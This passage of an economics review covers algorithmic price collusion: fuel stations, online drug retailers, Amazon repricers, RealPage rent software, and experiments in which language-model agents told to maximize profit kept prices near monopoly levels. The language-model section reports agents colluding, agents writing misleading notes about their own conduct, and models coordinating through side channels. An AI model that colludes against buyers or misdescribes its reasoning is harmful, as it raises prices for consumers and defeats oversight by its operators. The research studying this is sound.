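| Not before S's next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Almost at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 | 0.69 |

Both sellers gain from F's speed, and F gains more, although it always charges less. In the last row, it earns more than its share of the monopoly profit. MacKay and Brown warned the UK's competition regulator in a letter that fast software can look competitive because the firm using it charges less, but may still raise prices for all firms. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) imagine a shopper who finds the same pack of the allergy drug Allegra at $17, $14 and $13 and assumes $13 is the competitive price, though all three prices may be above it.

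If S buys software as fast as F's, and both firms remain free to choose a new price at every turn, prices return to 1, which neither firm wants. With the profits in the middle row, if both firms were slow, either would pay up to 21 percent of its profit to become the fast one. If both were fast, either would pay up to 8 percent of its profit to become slow again, even though its rival would gain more from the change.

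The result is different when both firms fix a pricing *rule* in advance and revise it only occasionally. If both programs charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price, both settle at 1.50, the monopoly price. If one firm abandons its rule and charges 1.20, the other's program lowers its price to 1.40, and the first firm earns 1.44 instead of 1.50. These rules have no memory and contain no threat. They match only a third of a rival's price cut, while the ordinary best reply matches half. Brown and MacKay point out that telling such rules from competitive ones requires detailed knowledge of demand. But they also prove that suitable linear rules can sustain almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so the theory shows that high prices are possible, not that they are likely. In their simulations, sellers who tried rules at random and kept the more profitable ones mostly ended up charging more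 than the competitive price.

### Allergy drugs at five online retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019, about 3.6 million observations. They anonymized the retailers as A to E. A and B could change prices at any hour, C changed them once a day between 3 and 6 in the morning, and D and E changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. Retailers that changed prices more often charged less. Compared with A's prices for identical products, B's were about 7 percent higher, C's about 10 percent, D's 28 percent and E's 33 percent.

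To find out whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones, the researchers compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the three days after a change at D, A changed the same product's price 0.8 more times than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 5.7. B made 0.3 more changes, compared with an average of 0.9. The researchers saw no such increase before D's change, which counts against a shared cause such as a jump in wholesale costs, because the faster firm would normally have reacted to that first. However, the test counts price increases and cuts alike, so it is evidence that A and B react to D, but not that they undercut it.

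In the 2021 version of the paper, Brown and MacKay used a simulation to estimate the effect on price levels. They fitted a demand model to the five retailers' average prices and market shares, then computed what prices and profits would be if all five set prices at the same time. Average prices in the fitted model were 5.2 percent higher than in that benchmark, and profits were 9.6 percent higher. Retailer A gained the most, with 22 percent more profit. Brown and MacKay had no sales data, so they estimated market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that all five retailers had the same costs.

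The 5.2 percent may be too high, because the simulation lets fast retailers respond before slow ones make any meaningful sales. In the data, the extra price changes at A and B took two to three days of a seven-day week to appear. The price gaps between retailers are also weaker evidence than they look, because differences in customers could explain them. In the simulation, E would charge 36 percent more than A even if all five retailers had identical technology, because fewer of E's customers are willing to shop elsewhere. Brown and MacKay did find that shipping costs could not explain the gaps, by comparing bottles that differed only in the number of tablets. The evidence is solid that retailers reprice on different schedules and that the fast ones react to the slow ones, as the theory requires, but the effect on allergy tablet prices has only been calculated, not observed.

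### German fuel stations

Fuel is easier to study because Germany requires stations to disclose every price change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study AI pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in pricing behavior, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary with the same title. They tracked four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the vendors' promotional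 material suggests the software reached the market.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from other stations in ways that affect profit. For example, a station might buy it because it expects more traffic, which would have raised its margin anyway. To address this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which might subsidize the software. That decision should not depend on the traffic at one particular station.

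With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins in those markets were almost 40 percent higher than in markets where no station adopted.

The direction of these results has been more consistent than their size. A 2020 draft listed under Assad gave 9 percent for the average and 28 percent for two-station markets in which both stations adopted. MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov after the paper was published, gives 30 percent for markets of two or three. The often-repeated claim that margins took about a year to rise also comes from a draft. Econlife (2020) reported it as the researchers' hypothesis about how long the programs needed to learn. Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper mentions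 no delay, so it is safer not to rely on that claim.

Better demand forecasting alone probably does not explain the increase, because it would also raise profits at stations with no competitor, and those stations saw no increase. Nor did a lone adopter in a small market. This is good evidence that competition weakened, but forecasting could still have contributed. If every station's software predicts the evening rush and raises its price, all the increases can hold, whereas a station that raised its price alone would lose customers to its neighbor. A brand may also have introduced the software together with some other change, such as a new pricing policy for all its stations, and the stand-in for headquarters' decisions cannot separate the two. And because the researchers identify adopters by their pricing habits, they could mistake a station that merely began to reprice faster by simpler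 means for an adopter.

The German pattern fits either fixed rules on both sides or learned punishment, and Brown and MacKay say much the same of the 2020 draft. It does not fit the story of sellers S and F, in which one fast firm is enough to raise prices and a second would bring them down again. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov liken this to punishment or price matching, but say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any fuel brand or software company.

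### Price cycles on Amazon

Two programs that each undercut the other will soon push the price down to whatever minimum their owners have set. Vendors of repricing software found a way to avoid this, in which the program regularly raises its price to try to get competitors to raise theirs too. Musolff calls this resetting in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*.

To see how a reset can work, suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them $10. They take turns changing their prices, and between turns one customer buys from the cheaper seller. If each seller's program charges $1 less than the other seller but never less than $11, both end up at $11 and split the customers. Each then makes $1 on half the customers, an average of 50 cents per customer.

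Suppose one owner now adds an instruction to return to $20 whenever the next cut would reach $12. The other program, still charging a dollar less than its rival, goes up to $19. The programs then take turns cutting the price by a dollar until it reaches $13, and the first program returns to $20. Over the eight turns of a full cycle, customers pay $15.63 on average. The seller that resets makes three of the eight sales and earns an average profit of $2.25 across all eight customers, while the seller that only undercuts makes five sales and averages $3.38. The seller that resets earns less than its rival, but more than four times what it earned before. This happens even if the rival's owner changes no settings and doesn't notice the new instruction.

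Economists call such patterns Edgeworth cycles and knew them from fuel markets long before this software existed. Musolff finds that a different model, in which merchants choose a rule and leave it to run, fits the online data better. In this model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Musolff proves in an appendix that when a resetting seller faces an undercutting one, prices and profits are the same for any sufficiently low minimum price the undercutter sets. The owner of the resetting program therefore has far more influence over the market price than the owner of the undercutting program.

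Firms that started using a repricing program cut their prices by 17 percent, and market prices fell by 9.7 percent. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A market that went through one change and then the other would end up roughly where it began, since 0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006. Musolff's estimates suggest that part of resetting's effect is to undo the price war that repricing started, though they do not show that any particular market followed this path.

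The price changes were observed, but the monopoly-price result comes from the model. The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the software caused the changes. A merchant may buy a repricing program just when competition gets tougher or stock has to be cleared, in which case prices would have fallen anyway. Demand may also have been recovering when some sellers turned resetting on, though that would not produce a regular sawtooth pattern. The cycles were still rare, even in a convenience sample of products where at least one merchant used a repricing tool. Musolff expects them to spread, and prices to rise significantly, if the available software stays the same.

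### Newer evidence from Sweden and Brazil

Friberg's Swedish study has an advantage over the German one because he knew which program each station used and when. Stations that adopted AI began changing prices much more often. Their average margins fell somewhat, but they charged relatively more when demand peaked in the afternoon, which looks like better forecasting rather than weaker competition. This does not contradict the German result, because German margins rose in local markets where every station had adopted. Sweden had only a handful of AI stations, so the study was unlikely to find such markets.

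Friberg does confirm one part of the mechanism. Among stations with a single competitor within a ten-minute drive, those with pricing programs, mostly rule-based ones, responded faster to price cuts than those that priced by hand. But Swedish fuel prices would move together anyway, so the software may only have sped up an existing practice. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) describes a market in which four companies sell about three-quarters of the fuel and closely follow each other's prices, with one firm leading.

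Economists at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, examined software from a company called Aprix that recommended a daily price to each client fuel station. They used weekly prices from 2015 to 2022 to compare clients with other stations in the same municipality. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) reports that gasoline prices at client stations rose by an extra 0.5 to 0.8 percent and ethanol prices by an extra 0.7 to 1.1 percent. CADE's economists called the effect low and warned that the comparison did not establish causation.

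These percentages refer to prices, while the German ones refer to margins. If a station keeps a tenth of the pump price, a 0.8 percent price increase adds 8 percent to its margin, not far from the German average. The comparison may also understate the effect, since stations in the same town compete with Aprix's clients and could have raised their own prices in response. But the economists did not know when each station had signed up, so they used early 2020 for all of them because the company's client base reportedly grew by 500 percent that year. The pandemic disrupted fuel demand everywhere at the same time, perhaps not equally at both groups of stations.

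The two newer studies support the finding that pricing programs respond quickly to price cuts. Neither reproduces the large increase in markets where all stations had adopted the programs, which has so far been found only in Germany.

### What the buyers of the software knew

Most of this evidence consists of prices, and it is hard to tell from them what anyone expected. The vendors' material is more revealing. Oliveira Neto quotes a brochure in which Aprix told station owners that a price war leaves all rivals worse off and offered its software as the way to raise profit with little risk of starting one. In a webinar, the company advised, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" Managers at client stations had to approve every recommended price, so those who had read the brochure did so knowing that the aim was to avoid price competition.

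Sellers on Amazon can make a similar choice in a settings menu. The Sling, in an article critical of the practice, lists options such as "avoid price wars" and "match but do not undercut". A merchant who picks the first option chooses the direction of the price but not the price itself. According to Musolff, the software companies developed resetting to escape fierce price competition, so in this case somebody did intend higher prices, though it may have been those companies rather than the merchant.

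The German station managers probably knew less, since adoption followed decisions at brand headquarters and the developers report that a large majority of users let the software run without intervening. Oil & Gas 360's *Artificial Intelligence Is Micro Adjusting Gasoline Prices to Capture Daily Margin* describes how software from a2i Systems, an early Danish vendor, was given a goal, such as higher sales, and worked out its own tactics. Two competing stations near Rotterdam that both used it roughly mirrored each other's price moves for a week. Vendors advertised higher margins, so a buyer of the software could reasonably expect them. But if the German results are right, the increase depended on whether the station across the road also adopted the software, which the buyer could not control.

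The theory gives slow online drug retailers a motive to stay slow, so their weekly pricing schedules may be strategic. Brown and MacKay also offer practical explanations, including old computer systems built for physical stores and the difficulty of managing stock when prices change all the time. Fast pricing was still seen as valuable. When Walmart bought the online retailer Jet.com in 2016, news reports stressed Jet.com's pricing technology as a major benefit.

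Brown and MacKay suggest barring pricing programs from using rivals' prices, or regulating how often firms may change their own, as Austria and Australia have done for fuel. In April 2026, Aprix accepted a settlement in Brazil that lets CADE inspect its pricing software and bars the company from requiring clients to adopt its recommendations.

A single station may have more power over local prices than its manager realizes. Margins did not rise in small German markets where even one station had not adopted the pricing software. If that also holds in reverse, which nobody has tested, one manager could lower prices across the neighborhood by switching the software off, though the station would lose some of its profit.

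## Language models told to maximize profit

A merchant who picks "avoid price wars" from a settings menu is choosing among goals that a vendor wrote, but with a language model the merchant can write the goal in ordinary sentences. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing and follow written instructions, called a prompt. Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in one market, which is the main reason to doubt that a real shop would use a program that can learn to keep prices high. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, because it can start setting prices at once.

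### From a prompt to a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind. They put a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each firm in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market. The model has no memory between calls, so each copy receives a new document every round. The document states the goal, the cost per unit and a price ceiling. A table lists both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with the firm's own sales and profits. The document ends with two files of notes, "plans" and "insights", that the model wrote in the previous round.

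The model writes out its reasoning, replaces the notes and sets a price. The demand formula, hidden from the model, then determines both firms' sales, and the next round begins. The two copies can communicate only through their prices, and neither prompt mentions that a program sets the rival's price.

The model stays the same throughout, so whatever it learns about the market has to be recorded in the table and the notes. Lee, who uses a similar design, gives a sample plan in which the seller keeps its price at 2.10 but promptly matches any competitor that charges less than 2.00. This plan is much like the pricing rules that fuel stations buy from vendors, except that the model wrote it and may drop it a round later. The manager contributes the goal at the top of the document.

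### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of that goal. In both, they told the model that its top priority was to maximize long-run profit and that it should explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

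The researchers ran 21 markets with each wording for 300 rounds. Prices under the second wording averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices under the first wording were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93, and the firms' joint profit came close to the monopoly level. The second wording had not told the model anything new, since agents given the first wording consistently answered yes when asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

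A manager could easily think the two versions meant the same thing. The effect of a deliberate change is just as hard to predict. In a third version, the researchers added to the second wording that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", hoping that less patient agents would compete harder. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. This result is consistent with the theory of tacit collusion, because a firm with only a mild preference for early profit is still patient enough to keep prices high.

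The effect of wording has held up better than the price levels. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The first wording again led to higher prices than the second, but only 5 percent of its runs ended above the monopoly price. With the second wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues reran the first wording in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and found an average price of 1.79. Average profits in those runs correspond to a collusion index of 0.43.

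### What the agents' notes reveal

The agents write their plans in English, so researchers can look there for the reasons behind their prices. Fish and colleagues found the phrase "price war" or "pricing war" in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a single warning about price wars, and had the model set that round's price again. Prices rose by about four cents on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

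The researchers also found that agents tend to lower their prices after a rival does, which they describe as consistent with punishment. But the cuts don't prove punishment, because ordinary competition would produce larger ones. Under the first wording, a ten-cent cut by the rival goes with a cut of about one cent in the next round, or about two cents in the long run if the rival's price stays down. A firm that charged its most profitable price each round would cut its price by about four cents.

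### Four companies' models in one market

Lee tested how much the results depend on whose model a firm uses. The experiment had four sellers, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller used the cheapest model that one of four companies offered in September 2026, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, and DeepSeek Flash. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first wording, with a table of 20 rounds instead of 100.

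Lee ran 11 market compositions 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. In four compositions, all sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another. In the last, every seller used a different model. The table shows the single-model markets, except that the opening prices are averages over all the markets in which a model took part. The other figures describe the last 50 rounds.

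| Model | Opening price | Final price | Collusion index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

The Claude sellers captured 79 percent of what they could gain by acting as a monopoly, the Gemini sellers 72 percent, the DeepSeek sellers 24 percent and the GPT sellers none, even though the GPT sellers were not competing. In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers leave the market. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Buyers did about as badly as they would have under a monopoly, while the sellers earned slightly less on average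 than under competition.

Four of the Gemini runs went wrong in a similar way. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in these runs all four stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about sixteen times as much, but the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

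The notes were no more reliable in the DeepSeek markets. Half of these markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents described the outcome as tacit collusion in both cases, so an investigator who relied on the notes would have accused the competitive sellers too.

Lee calls the high prices collusion, but inertia seems to have sustained them more than the threat of punishment. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to about half of all new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that, they did so only about one time in five, and they seldom changed their prices at all.

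### Why the price leader earned least

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers gained by charging slightly less. The Gemini sellers ended at an average price of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers at 1.79. At exactly those prices, each DeepSeek seller gets 27 percent more customers than each Gemini seller and earns 0.197 a round instead of 0.167, a difference equal to a quarter of the gain from monopoly. Economists call it price leadership when one firm's high price makes the market profitable and firms priced just below it take the extra customers.

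The Gemini sellers would each have earned more, 0.178, if both had matched the price of 1.79. But after round 30, they lowered their prices in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts, so the DeepSeek sellers kept their advantage to the end.

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to raise prices, but it earned the least of the three colluding models. When all four models competed, Gemini again came third, and Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. A manager at one of the DeepSeek firms would have seen that the software charged less than its rivals and earned more, but would have had no sign that the profit depended on a competitor's high price.

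Mixing different models in a market did not reliably lower prices. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, the highest of all, while the market with all four models averaged 0.02. However, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its single-model counterparts under Lee's main correction for multiple tests. GPT sellers had a much clearer effect on price stability. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

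### What the model is allowed to see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the information it received and the form of its answer. Their main market makes competition as strong as possible. Two firms sell identical products that cost 0.10 to make, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper firm gets every customer. The competitive price is between 0.10 and 0.126.

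They first tested seven ordinary learning programs in every possible pairing for ten million rounds. One of them, upper confidence bound (UCB), favors prices it has rarely tried. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Five of the seven pairings with UCB did too, but when two UCB programs faced each other, prices stayed close to the maximum. Most standard learners therefore compete in this market, which agrees with the proofs about no-regret programs. However, the seven did not include Q-learning, and firms gain more from undercutting here than in Calvano and colleagues' market. Proximal policy optimization, which Frick found charging high prices in that market, competed in five of its seven pairings here.

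Gemini 3 Flash produced very high prices in one setup and competitive prices in another. In the first, it received the full record of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and set a single price each round. Two such agents kept prices so high that buyers got only 15 percent of the surplus, the total difference between what the goods were worth to buyers and what they cost to make. In the second, the model received only a summary of its own results at each price. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and software used those probabilities to draw the actual prices at random. Prices fell to the competitive range, and buyers got 95 percent of the surplus. The 50-round version used Fish and colleagues' first wording, so that wording doesn't guarantee high prices.

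Because these setups differ in several ways, the researchers also changed one feature at a time in Calvano and colleagues' market, with five runs for each variant. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, lowered prices about halfway to the competitive level. Doing both lowered them further, and the complete 50-round setup left them 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The information a model receives therefore matters much more than the format of its answer. At least 96 percent of the agents' notes discussed the rival when the agents had the full record and the rival's prices, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and no rival prices.

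Hiding rivals' prices from only one firm's agent may not bring prices down to the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw summaries and set probabilities every round. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the market price averaged 0.36 over the last 100 rounds, the most that buyers would pay. When it could not, the price was 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. The second agent's own sales showed that high prices were working, and it raised its prices after its rival did. It earned 71 percent of the profit by mostly pricing just below a rival that kept returning to a high price, much as the DeepSeek sellers did in Lee's markets. These were single runs, so the exact figures may not hold.

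A firm could want a language model even if the model never raised prices. The agent that saw summaries and updated every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit against four standard learning programs over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The result can be worse for buyers when the agent faces a program that follows a simple rule. One such program raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it by a step after every round without one. The agent with the full record matched that program's price from the third round on. Both then made sales in every round, so both reached the maximum price by round 21.

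### Mixing patient and impatient agents

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices depend on firms being alike in ways that real competitors seldom are. They start from the theory of tacit collusion. Let C be a firm's profit at the high price, N its profit under competition, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and *r* the chance that its rival detects the cut and responds. Holding the high price is worthwhile only if the firm weights the next round's profit by at least

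(D − C) ÷ (D − C + *r* × (C − N)).

With the monopoly price and the most profitable undercut in the two-firm market, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices the undercut and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. Both firms have to meet their thresholds to keep prices high, so prices should fall if even one firm is impatient or cannot see what its rival charges.

They tested this in the two-firm market, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs per condition. In the prompt, they told patient agents to weight each round's profit at 0.95 of the previous round's, and impatient agents to ignore the future. They repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The table's collusion index is calculated from the average price, assuming both firms charge it.

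| The two agents | DeepSeek-R1: price | Index | GPT-5-mini: price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Both patient, one cannot see rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |
| Both patient, told not to collude | not tested | | 1.04 | −1.76 |

With DeepSeek-R1, the results match the theory. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level when both agents were patient, 10 percent when only one was, and 7 percent when one could not see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues say that GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern, and its prices do fall in both mixed cases. But two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged much more than the monopoly price, which reduced their profits. Adding an impatient agent lowered prices to 2.00 and raised the firms' profits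 almost to the maximum. Buyers paid less, but the price was still close to the monopoly level, so the result was not competitive.

The paper's results on the number of sellers are also less reassuring than they look. It reports that three, four and five patient DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, but it uses the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, in all three comparisons. The three agents' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. For five sellers, the competitive price is about 1.31, while the agents' lowest price at the end averaged 1.51, about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

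### Instructions and penalties

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this without explaining how to comply, two patient GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices almost to cost, far below the competitive price, which left each firm about a tenth of its competitive profit. A firm would have good reason to delete such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether it had.

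Other experiments found the instruction less effective. Lee summarizes one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, even though the models tested included GPT-5 Mini. Firms in that experiment chose quantities of two products instead of prices. In an earlier experiment with the same market, language models had colluded by dividing the products between them. An agent told not to collude may recognize price-matching as collusion more readily than a quiet division of the market. Garra tried a milder approach, a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Under the first wording, the warning lowered a price-based index from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

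Outside enforcement worked in both experiments that tried it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that it reduced collusion where the written ban had failed. In Garra's version, a simulated regulator kept a running total of each firm's overcharges. Each round, it multiplied that total by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The index fell to 0.08, although the agents saw only their reduced profits and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognized a penalty.

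However, the regulator in this simulation knew the competitive price exactly, and a real one would have to estimate it. Garra's other remedy also relied on knowing the competitive price. A third seller that set random prices around the two-firm competitive price of 1.47 pushed the two agents' prices to 1.33, below the new competitive level of 1.38. Somebody would also have to run that seller and bear any losses. Garra used seven runs per condition, so the ranking of these remedies is tentative.

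### Who uses language models to set prices

There is little public evidence about real sellers. Fish and colleagues cite reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods owned by Alibaba. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta announced that it was using generative AI to set a portion of its domestic fares. They also mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop. They consider such uses too recent to have produced much public data, and neither paper estimates how many sellers use these tools. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, but that figure covers all kinds of AI.

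Whether a person approves the price depends on how the firm sets up its system. Bichler and colleagues cite a design for merchant agents, which Anthropic published in September 2026, that lets an agent prepare a price change and leave it for an operator to approve. In the laboratory markets, every price took effect without review. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Keppo and colleagues report whether an employee approves each price at the airlines or Xianyu.

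Requiring a shopkeeper's approval would catch some mistakes more easily than others. The shopkeeper might well refuse to charge 3.00 for something that usually sells for 1.50, but a price of 1.80 that rivals also charge would look normal, and the agent could truthfully say it was profitable. Asking the model about its intentions doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

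Real agents may also have more ways to coordinate than the agents in these experiments had. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate by means other than prices, and did so to collude.

Bichler and colleagues recommend that firms record the model version, the prompt, any other input the model received, the price it recommended and any change a person made. An investigator could then rerun the same model on the same input, with one sentence altered or the rival's prices hidden, to see whether the recommended price changes.

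## Shared rent-pricing software and the RealPage cases

Most of the pricing programs described so far worked for one seller and learned about rivals from the prices those rivals posted. A pricing vendor is a company whose software recommends or sets prices for several competing firms, and it can also collect private records from all of them. The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to many of the largest American landlords. Buildings with about 3 million apartments use its two main programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM).

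The fullest public account of these programs is the amended complaint that federal and state prosecutors filed in January 2025, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It quotes internal documents and testimony at length, but it presents only one side's case, and no trial has tested it. According to the complaint, RealPage estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the market for such software. Courthouse News reported the figure as 80 percent of rental properties, which is a much larger claim.

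### From lease records to a daily rent

Each landlord that uses YieldStar or AIRM agrees to share its lease records, which RealPage updates every night. The records contain the rent tenants actually pay after discounts, the length of each lease, renewals, applications and visits by prospective tenants. A competitor could not get most of this from public listings, which show asking rents for vacant apartments but not renewals. RealPage also drew on records from landlords that used its other products, covering over 16 million apartments in total, and made more than 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and occupancy.

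According to the complaint, AIRM used competitors' records in three stages:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained models of supply and demand on millions of leases. It then applied largely the same learned parameters to every client in the country.
2. Every night, the program forecast each building's vacancies and applications, compared actual leasing with its forecast, and recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments.
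3. After a manager had set the floor plan's rent, the program worked out a price for each apartment, move-in date and lease length.

In the second stage, the program picked similar buildings nearby and calculated a range from their lowest to their highest rents, smoothed over time. It also estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent. RealPage told one client that this could justify "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for that day".

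The program could recommend an increase even when a building's own supply and demand were in balance. Suppose a floor plan rents for $2,000, halfway between a market minimum of $1,800 and a maximum of $2,200. If both limits rise by $50, keeping the same position means charging $2,050. If all the buildings in the range follow this rule, they pass the increase on to one another in full, and the rule never reverses it. The two sellers of the fly book had multipliers whose product was 1.27, so their prices grew exponentially. Here the equivalent figure is 1, so rents stay where the last change left them until the vacancy forecasts move them back.

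The third stage included a feature to keep too many leases from ending at once. If many apartments would come free in twelve months, the program raised the price of a twelve-month lease relative to an eleven- or thirteen-month lease. It never lowered a price because few apartments would come free. An optional setting also accounted for when competitors' leases would end, and one of the largest landlords used it at 98 percent of its properties. Because this adjustment came after the manager's decision, competitors' data could affect rents even if the manager rejected every recommendation.

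### Accepting and refusing a recommendation

RealPage asked managers to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept the new rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. Managers could accept the recommendations for any number of floor plans with one click, but they had to refuse them one floor plan at a time and give a business reason for each refusal. RealPage told managers that the reason should be something the program could not account for, such as construction nearby, and not just a preference for another price.

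These reasons went to a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's supervisor. Some landlords employed their own advisers, but RealPage required those advisers to pass a course and an exam. One client complained that the design made it "hard to do anything but" accept.

Landlords could also let the program accept its own recommendations automatically. By default, automatic acceptance covered changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, or $60 and $160 on a rent of $2,000. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off. In internal training, RealPage described the aim as getting clients to accept very wide limits. It told advisers to suggest that reluctant clients turn the feature on with limits of zero, so that the program accepted nothing automatically, and to argue for wider limits later.

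Managers nevertheless often rejected the recommended rent. Between January 2017 and June 2023, they set the rent for new leases within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time. But nearly 60 percent of rents were within 2.5 percent of it, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. Prosecutors take the last two figures as evidence that the program influenced rents, but this evidence is weak because rents seldom change much overnight. A manager who ignored the program and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5 percent of the recommendation too. Measuring the program's influence would require knowing what managers would have charged without it.

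### Limits on price cuts

The complaint's most specific allegations concern four rules, which RealPage called guardrails, that changed the recommendation after the main calculation. The simplest prevented both programs from recommending a rent below the market minimum. The market maximum was only a soft limit, which recommendations could exceed. In one case, RealPage compared a client's building with others more than 100 miles away, although there were suitable ones within five miles. It explained that the building would otherwise have been at the top of its market, which would have made increases harder to recommend.

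Under a rule called the governor, the program recommended the newly calculated rent when it was expected to bring in more revenue than the day before, and the recent average rent when it was expected to bring in less. Suppose the recent average is $2,000, and the calculated rent is $2,030 on half of all days and $1,970 on the rest. The governor replaces the $1,970 recommendations with $2,000, which raises the average recommendation from $2,000 to $2,015. If managers adopt these rents, the recent average rises too, and over time it approaches $2,030.

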